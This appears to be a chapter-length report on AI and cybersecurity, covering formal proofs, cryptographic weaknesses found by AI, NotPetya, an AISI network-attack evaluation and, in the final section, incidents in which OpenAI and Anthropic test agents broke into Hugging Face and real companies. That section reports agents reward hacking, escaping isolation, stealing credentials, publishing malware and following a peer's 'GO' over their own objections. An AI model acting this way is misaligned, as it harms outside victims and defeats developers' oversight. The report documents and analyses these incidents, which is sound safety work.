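EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these proofs. They cover 239 test programs, but not the parts of a library that those programs never reach. They apply only to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. They also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, so they exclude some of the hardest bugs, which appear when two parts of a program change the same data at once.

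Most servers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V. The same source code becomes different instructions on x86, so the proofs do not carry over automatically, although the bug fixes do. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering an entire x86 program as it runs on Linux. The proof covers only one program, but the method is designed to be reused.

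### Removing whole classes of flaw

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs easy enough to produce, security may no longer depend on patching flaws before attackers exploit them. For some kinds of flaw, proving before release that new code has none could bring the rate of new flaws (*a* in the equation from the chapter on Sacks) close to zero.

Programmers can get part of this benefit without proving anything. The hospital's software had this flaw because its language allowed the program to write past the end of its reserved memory. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Go, prevent this by checking every such access or rejecting unsafe code at compile time. A title of 5,000 characters would then cause a controlled error, even if the programmer had forgotten the length check. The program might stop, which could disrupt the hospital's work, but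 the attacker would not control the machine.

Google's experience with Android, its phone operating system, is encouraging. The company reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. They did not have to rewrite all the old code, because most memory errors turn up in recent code.

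Yet memory-safe programs have other flaws. Java is memory-safe, and 12 of the 18 real flaws that DARPA counted were in Java projects. The planted Java flaws included infinite loops and code that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. Ordinary fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in programs written in C, which is not memory-safe, but only four of the 23 in Java. Part of the gap came from the choice of flaws and poorer starting inputs for the Java tests. Still, memory-safe languages seem to remove many of the flaws that automatic tools find most easily and leave those that depend on what the program is supposed to do.

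### What a proof about code leaves out

A proof can be correct and still describe the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital's proof assumes that each character fills one slot, while the real program stores an accented letter in two. A title of 150 accented letters then passes the length check but needs 300 slots and overflows the memory. Anthropic, Theorem and Zellic avoided this kind of mismatch by working on the compiled program, which contains the instructions the processor runs. But somebody still has to decide what those instructions should achieve. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been verified, because people mean very different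 things by "verified".

A proof also assumes that the processor behaves like its mathematical model. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors that let one program read another's secrets even if the software contained no mistake. And a proof doesn't cover how people use the program. Even if PaperCut had been free of bugs, an administrator could have given it more privileges than it needed or told a convincing caller the password. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites an IBM finding that most data breaches result from human error.

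### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Even perfect code, correctly specified and carefully run, can depend on a mathematical problem that turns out to be easier than people thought. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The owner of an RSA key chooses two secret prime numbers and publishes their product. If the primes are 53 and 61, the product is 3,233, and anyone can recover them by trial and error. Real products have hundreds of digits, which makes trial and error impractical. If someone found a fast way to factor such numbers, a proof that a program carries out RSA correctly would still be valid, but the program would no longer protect anything.

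The best published method for ordinary computers takes roughly

exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number N. By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit key, and a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, as Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves (Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

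These attacks still require substantial resources. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and that the research cut the required computation by a factor of 3.5. At 1,000 queries a second, the device being queried would take 46 days to answer them all. A reduction of this size matters for a key that was already near the limit of what can be attacked, but it makes no practical difference to 2,048-bit keys.

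A large enough quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key size. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore adopted post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The two most prominent, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them amounts to solving a large set of equations with small errors added, which school algebra could solve if the errors weren't there. The equations are built from a repeating pattern to keep keys short, and an attacker might be able to exploit that pattern.

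On November 30 Anthropic published an algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that does exploit it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, the attack takes about n^(c log n) steps on a quantum computer for a fixed number of repeated blocks of size *n*, where *c* is a constant. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would square the number of steps in an exponential attack, but in this one the number rises only from 2^(64c) to 2^(81c), taking logarithms to base 2.

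Whether the attack is a practical danger depends on *c*. The standards fix *n* at 256, so if *c* were 1, the attack would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, which a powerful attacker might one day manage. If *c* were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, which is infeasible. The panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far beyond practical reach. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

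The panel expects the attack to improve soon, though it could not say whether improvements would make the standards easier to break in practice. But Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the repeating pattern, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using those lattices.

A weakness is much easier to deal with if it is found before anyone depends on the scheme. In July, Mythos Preview spent about 60 hours on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating, and found a hidden symmetry that two years of expert review had missed. For the smallest test version, this reduced the work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

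### Changing the cryptography

Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each company had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before the models found them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies had announced three days earlier that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

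Sacks's remark that the bugs are already in the code doesn't quite fit this case, because the code may be flawless. Patching a single program won't help. The cryptographic method has to be replaced everywhere it is used, and this migration is harder than installing an update. Two machines can communicate only if both support the same method, so a hospital that switches early must keep the old one available for clinics that have not switched. The hospital also has to find every place it uses the old method, including in equipment whose manufacturer has closed.

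In a June order on cryptography, the White House told federal agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026)). In December, the National Security Agency told operators of classified and military networks to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their deadlines forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

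Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) criticises this secrecy in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, and it does leave owners unable to tell which systems to change first. But naming a method would also tell attackers where to search, and in the case Schneier described, AI agents needed little more than a rumour to find a software flaw. The secrecy might have to last for years here, whereas for a flaw that can be patched it has to last only until the update is ready.

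The cryptographers' panel recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a method quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch methods as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. This ability would also protect the patching system. Computers use digital signatures to check that an update really comes from the vendor, so anyone who could forge those signatures could present malicious software as a security fix.

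Delay is especially harmful for information that must stay secret for a long time, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital takes three years to migrate and its records must stay secret for 20. The last records it sends under the old method are safe only if nobody can break that method for the next 23 years. Migrating in one year would reduce this to 21, but it would not protect records that someone has already copied.

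## NotPetya and the size of the worst cyberattacks

The unpatched servers and ageing cryptography described in the previous chapters could lead to a catastrophe only if a cyberattack can be catastrophic. The costliest attack on record is NotPetya, which began in Ukraine on June 27, 2017. NotPetya was a worm that scrambled the data on the machines it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the files. US prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the attack.

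### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya first arrived as an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The attackers had taken over the program's update servers, so customers who updated promptly were the first to receive the worm. Inside a company's network, it spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so one unpatched machine could be enough to lose the whole network. The worm searched internal networks rather than the open internet, so it mostly reached foreign companies through their offices or partners in Ukraine.

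Installing Microsoft's patch everywhere would have slowed NotPetya but not necessarily stopped it. Companies also needed to limit how much access one stolen password gave, and they could not have secured M.E.Doc's update servers by changing their own code.

### The $10 billion estimate

Andy Greenberg, a journalist who reconstructed the attack for *Wired* in 2018, reported that NotPetya struck at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies, two airports and more than 22 banks. A Ukrainian minister estimated that it wiped 10% of the country's computers. Greenberg also listed the losses of six international companies:

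| Company | Business | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx (through TNT Express) | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelēz | Food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

The losses in the table add up to about $2.3 billion. The usual figure of $10 billion comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House did not publish its calculation, and more than three quarters of the total comes from losses outside the table. The individual figures are also uncertain. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, about 60% more than the amount in the table.

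The true total could easily be half or twice the estimate, but this would not change the comparison with a catastrophe. In 2017 the world economy produced about $10 billion of goods and services every hour. Bossert said nobody died, though delayed operations can harm patients in ways an official count would miss. NotPetya was well above California's financial threshold for a catastrophic risk and far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

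### Recovery, and a power cut in Ghana

Maersk, which had about a fifth of the world's container-shipping capacity, lost the use of 17 of its 76 port terminals. Its ships could still sail, but terminal staff didn't know what was in the containers, and lorries queued for miles outside the gates. Employees took bookings through personal email and messaging accounts. Maersk's chairman later said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and that its shipping volume fell by only 20% in that time.

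Maersk's recovery nearly failed early on. The company had backups of most of its data, but not of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which part of the network. It had about 150 of them around the world, each with a copy of the same information. The copies protected against the failure of one server, but NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data to Britain, so employees flew the server's drive there.

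How lucky Maersk was depends on how often such servers go offline. Suppose each of the 150 is offline for one hour a week, at times unrelated to the others. Then the chance that at least one is offline at any given moment is 1 − (167/168)^150, or about 59%. If each is offline for only an hour a month, the chance falls to about 19%. More reliable servers would therefore have made it less likely that a copy survived. Maersk would not have had to rely on chance if it had kept one copy permanently offline.

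### One real blackout and one imagined

NotPetya mainly destroyed data. An attack on essential services could do more harm to people. In December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined a much worse attack in *Business Blackout*, a study from the same year. In their scenario, malicious software gets into the control rooms of power stations in the northeastern United States, stays inactive for a time, and then physically damages 50 generators. The blackout affects 93 million people. Some get their power back within a day, but others wait for weeks. The US economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the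 most severe version.

The number of people affected in the scenario is about 400 times the number of customers affected by the Ukrainian attack. The damage to the generators is just as important, because replacing a large generator can take many months, whereas a crew can close a switch in a minute. Without that damage, the scenario would be much more like a larger version of Ukraine's blackout. Lloyd's considered the attack possible but improbable, and used it to test whether insurers could survive the claims.

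In 2023 Lloyd's modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated the loss to the world economy at $3.5 trillion, or between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion depending on severity. The $3.5 trillion is spread over five years, an average of $700 billion a year, which is about 0.7% of world output. Only the most severe version exceeds the $10 trillion loss that Bostrom and Ćirković would count as a global catastrophe. The estimates assume that the attack succeeds, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could carry it out. Lloyd's members also sell insurance against such losses.

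### Why the predicted catastrophe has not come

Officials and security experts have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since at least the early 2000s. Joshua Saxe, who set up Meta's team for testing the hacking abilities of AI models and has since co-founded a security company, told ChinaTalk that militaries have mostly been disappointed by their attempts to cause serious physical damage through hacking. He thinks the high point may have been Stuxnet, the US-Israeli attack that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. He recalled that it disabled a couple of hundred centrifuges. Outside analysts have estimated about 1,000, but even that loss only delayed the programme.

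Saxe questions why anyone expected hacking to have the effects of bombing. People can often operate computer-controlled physical systems by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did. Russia has since done far more damage to Ukraine's power stations with missiles than it ever did with software.

Backups limit the damage in a similar way. A company that loses all its data but keeps a clean copy can recover after a terrible few weeks, and it still has its factories, ships and staff. Buildings destroyed by an earthquake and people killed by an epidemic can't be restored from a copy.

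Many potential attackers also have little to gain. A criminal who wipes a power company's computers cannot collect a ransom for restoring them. In Raconteur, the security specialist Max Heinemeyer says that anyone who released another worm like NotPetya would have every police force in the world after them. He thinks such a worm would more likely come from a state, which could use it only once because defenders would then learn to stop it. But states usually avoid attacking each other's power and water systems outside wartime. They also have reason to fear losing control of a worm, since NotPetya infected Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft.

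None of these motives prevented NotPetya. Russia was already fighting in Ukraine, and nobody has arrested the officers the United States charged. Fear of punishment probably restrains criminal gangs more than it restrains a government at war.

Martin Casado's comparison with early worms points to a further limit on the damage. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) recalls how fast those worms spread. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about 10% of the internet in less than a day. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached nearly every machine it could infect. At that rate, it would take about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes, to go from one machine to 75,000, roughly the number that researchers counted. By contrast, the PaperCut agents needed more than a day to break into 440 servers.

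Slammer stopped growing because it ran out of machines to infect, since it could infect only those with one flaw in Microsoft's database software. Experts quoted by Lawfare wrote in 2003 that worms spread so quickly because "nearly all computers have the same vulnerabilities". A worm that depends on one flaw cannot reach every organisation if they use different software or configure it differently.

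MalwareTech concludes that known defences can stop even the fastest attacks and that none of these defences require AI. The old worms do show that speed alone does not cause a catastrophe. But in 2003 an office could usually disconnect for a day and carry on with paper and telephones. Today the telephones may run over the same network, and fewer staff remember how to use the paper forms.

### The test on Zero Energy

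On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its strongest evidence so far that AI can carry out a long attack without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Unlike most earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find, and it followed many standard security practices. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built the network over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

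| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Progress had been very quick since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a much easier network with a planted route. AISI reported that the model succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

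The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions, so an ordinary customer would probably not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The network was also smaller than most real ones, with no cloud services and no employees using it. A smaller network takes less time to explore but offers fewer ways in.

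Twelve successes in a row on the same network would be surprising if the model's true success rate there were below about 78%. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against other companies, whose networks have other weaknesses. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better instructions or more time might reveal further abilities.

The test shows that a network can pass an expert review and still contain routes that nobody intended, so hardening by design was not enough here. But because of the setup error, the result is better evidence about moving around inside a network than about getting into it. The next version of the test will measure the two separately. This test also cannot show whether people watching the network would have stopped the attack, although a median of 15 hours would have given them some time to notice it.

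A second evaluation suggests the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that required models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### Which protections AI weakens

This limit could matter for a second NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, finds that the main obstacle to building a worm that destroys data, even with AI's help, is obtaining an exploit that works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without a user doing anything. NotPetya's creators did not have to develop theirs, because hackers had stolen it from the US National Security Agency and published it. A long list of ordinary flaws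 would not have replaced it, and *Cyber Superstorms* points out that attackers never exploit many of those. Irregular's "Elite" category may not match GovAI's definition, but models that could solve tasks in it would probably help more people obtain such exploits.

AI also weakens the protection that comes from using different systems. Gary McGraw, who heads a nonprofit on AI security, told Fortune (2026) that a worm directed by a model could look for any bug instead of relying on one. He said even an open-weight model was now good enough for this. If a fifth of organisations have a certain flaw, a worm like Slammer that relies on it can reach at most that fifth, but a worm that adapts could use other flaws to reach more.

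Slammer was only 376 bytes long, though, while even a small open-weight model takes up many gigabytes and needs a powerful machine to run on. An adaptive worm that used one would therefore spread far more slowly or have to communicate with a computer elsewhere, and defenders could notice either. It would probably look more like the PaperCut campaign, repeated against many kinds of software, than like an outbreak that is over in ten minutes.

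Motives are harder to change with technology. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. But the number of groups matters as well as their goals. Saxe thinks that AI may do more for countries with weak hacking programmes, and for armed groups with none, than for the most advanced states, which already have skilled staff. Suppose five groups can carry out a devastating attack and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5%. If a hundred groups could do it, with the same reluctance, the chance would be 63%. (The numbers are illustrative, and groups new to such attacks would probably fail more often.)

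Offline backups survive even a more capable attacker. An intruder with enough time may find backups that are connected to the network, and an AI agent can search for as long as it takes. A shortage of people to rebuild systems may be the greater problem. Maersk brought in hundreds of Deloitte consultants to help it recover, and if fifty companies of its size had needed the same help in the same week, most would have had to wait. AI agents could do some of the rebuilding if victims could still get online to use them.

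Manual controls don't depend on how skilled the attacker is, but AI could increase the number of simultaneous attacks. Saxe asks what would have happened if Russia had cut the power in a hundred places at once during an invasion. A hundred blackouts like the one in 2015 would affect 22.5 million customers. The blackouts would still last only hours if there were enough crews, but a country at war may not have them. Saxe gives "substantial probability" to a future in which such attacks have strategic effects, though he takes no firm position on how likely they are. In November the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

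The same tools could restore some of the lost protection. Saxe points out that even huge companies have only dozens of people investigating signs of an intrusion, and thousands of AI agents could do this work instead. A hospital might then be able to afford the kind of security team that Zero Energy lacked. He believes AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, but accepts that real organisations adopt these tools slowly.

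Restrictions on the most capable models give defenders some time. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one might match GPT-6.2 Astra in the spring of 2027. But AISI, which measured that gap, cautioned that its measurement did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

### Costly or catastrophic

Cybercrime as a whole already costs far more than NotPetya did. Saxe cites estimates of $500 billion to $1 trillion a year and thinks the total has been growing by about 10% annually. The FBI counts only about $20 billion, mostly from scams, but its figure is limited to losses that victims report, largely in the United States. Even so, the gap between these figures shows that the total is very uncertain. Saxe agreed with his interviewer's description of cybercrime as a "wart" on the world economy rather than a catastrophe.

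Saxe thinks coding agents have made programmers three times as productive. If AI did the same for criminals and losses rose in proportion, the higher estimate would become $3 trillion a year, comparable to the fall in world output in 2020. It would still not be a catastrophe in the sense used here, because most of it would be many separate losses from which people recover. Some of it would also be money transferred to others rather than wealth destroyed.

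David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, considers cyberattacks far less severe than an engineered pandemic or human extinction, but very likely more immediate. He argues that much of the world's technology is insecure but left alone because attacking it isn't worth anyone's effort. AI changes this by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a criminal could expect to make $1,000 by breaking into a small clinic. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, the clinic is safe however bad its software is, but if an AI agent can do it for $168, the clinic becomes a target.

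Sceptics reply that defensive efforts would grow with the losses. Technology companies worth trillions of dollars would spend heavily to protect their business, and they can afford to search for flaws more thoroughly than criminals can. Many organisations have also neglected simple precautions because attacks cost them little, so they could improve quickly once attacks became expensive. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped — for now at least* reports similar disagreement among experts. In it, the philosopher Carissa Véliz warns that society cannot just wait for vital systems to fail and then fix them, while others think this underestimates how much AI can help defenders.

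The sceptics' reply is persuasive about crime that grows over several years, because criminals need their victims to stay in business and defenders have time to respond. It is less so about a surprise attack in wartime, when the first serious losses might come all at once. Technology companies' wealth also wouldn't necessarily help Manheim's clinic, which has to pay for its own security.

Cyberattacks have been very costly, but none so far has borne out the assumptions needed to call the risk catastrophic. NotPetya destroyed data that companies could rebuild, and the Ukrainian blackout ended the same day. Mass death or lasting collapse would probably require attackers to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or to disable many essential services together and keep them disabled while people tried to restore them. AI makes the second more plausible by letting a few operators run many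 attacks at once. Zero Energy shows that the models can complete one such attack on a hardened company network when no security team is there to respond. Keeping a country's power grid disabled while its engineers worked to restore it would be much harder.

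## The Hugging Face intrusion: when the model is the attacker

People launched NotPetya and the PaperCut attacks on purpose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic then searched its records and found similar break-ins, and Meta and Google later confirmed others. In these cases the attacker was a model that its developer was trying to control, so the developer could work on the attacker as well as the target.

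### A test with no known answers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a piece of software to obtain a secret string called a flag. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public models to measure how well the models could hack without them. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

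OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks and that some may have no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the intrusion, 93% were among those 198. Agents that got stuck left their test environment and looked for the answers on the internet, guessing that Hugging Face might have them. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

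Between July 10 and 13, the agents used previously unknown flaws and login details that people had left exposed online to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took full control of one server, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a dataset that anyone could read. The agents also used four accounts belonging to other people on other services. Over the following week, they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a group of research machines.

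Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site, or the software it distributes. Many developers build on those models, so tampering with them could have spread the damage far beyond Hugging Face.

The agents spent days attacking Hugging Face without improving their scores. Most already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating, but some had concluded from the public description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

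### Who noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. The language model that Hugging Face uses to sort security alerts linked several of them together. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack, which is the problem Bengio and colleagues had described. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

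When Hugging Face published its statement on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI noticed the intrusion into its own network on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that its own models had carried out the attack.

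There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On July 4, agents caused an outage in a service that OpenAI's researchers used. The security team closed one gap, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but those leading the response did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. By July 8, agents had found new ways out.

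OpenAI had, in effect, patched its system and kept the same agents working on the same impossible tasks. A more thorough patch might have lasted longer, but this one lasted only a few days against agents that kept looking for another way around it.

### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face treated the incident as a security problem. It fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. Because the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

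OpenAI blamed both its security and its models. It identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour. The first was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Attempts at complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had then rewarded them. In the other three, the agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and took on one another's goals.

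The last of these could override an agent's own objections. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused throughout, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated independently and found about 1,200 agents involved in the joint effort to cheat. A tendency to go along with other agents is much more dangerous in a group of that size, even if many of its members have scruples.

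OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its tests. It also began requiring monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or testing. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

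It also changed its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from peers that have no authority to give them. It paused some training of new models while making these changes, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

One of OpenAI's later experiments supports both kinds of change. Using ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100, so the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. The instructions and harness made the models less likely to attempt a break-in, but did not make any target harder to break into.

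### Four incidents with Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After a fourth came to light in August, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the security firm Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to get online. The prompts also lacked a list of the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

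| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation |
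| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Called them simulated for most of the run, then recognised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

The six runs behind the first three incidents make up about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system if it could, because Anthropic has not said how many of the other runs had an open connection.

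In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and contrasted this with OpenAI's models, which had broken out of their test. In August, according to TechSpot, Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" but added that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September, it withdrew the July judgement and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

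### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Early in the run, Claude Mythos 5 considered that its surroundings might be real and wrote that publishing the malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was probably in a simulation and spent hours trying to register an account so that it could publish the package. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

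To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way.

This comparison is suggestive, but part of the gap has an innocent explanation. The copies were shown each item without the context of the exercise, whereas the original model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to discount slight evidence that it did.

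Anthropic's next experiment was a better test of that explanation. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed what the model did.

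Once the model read a flat statement that the host was on the public internet, it never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model could therefore respect a limit, but it needed far more certainty than a careful person would before it stopped.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The real run had more than 1,800 actions, so a sentence at the top of the prompt might have had little effect by the end. This weakens Anthropic's July suggestion that a clearer prompt would probably have prevented the incidents, although a prompt that named the permitted systems might have kept the model from going out of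 scope in the first place.

Anthropic called the two problems biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even though this could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 showed recklessness without much biased reasoning, since it correctly identified the company as real and barely questioned whether it had permission to attack it. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

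The internal research model had been the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. Anthropic also replayed that moment, and the model stopped in only about 5% of the replays, so the company's optimism had rested largely on a lucky run.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide their actions. The models gave too much weight to finishing the task and too little to its limits. This is much less alarming than a model plotting against its developer, but it did not help the companies whose systems the models entered.

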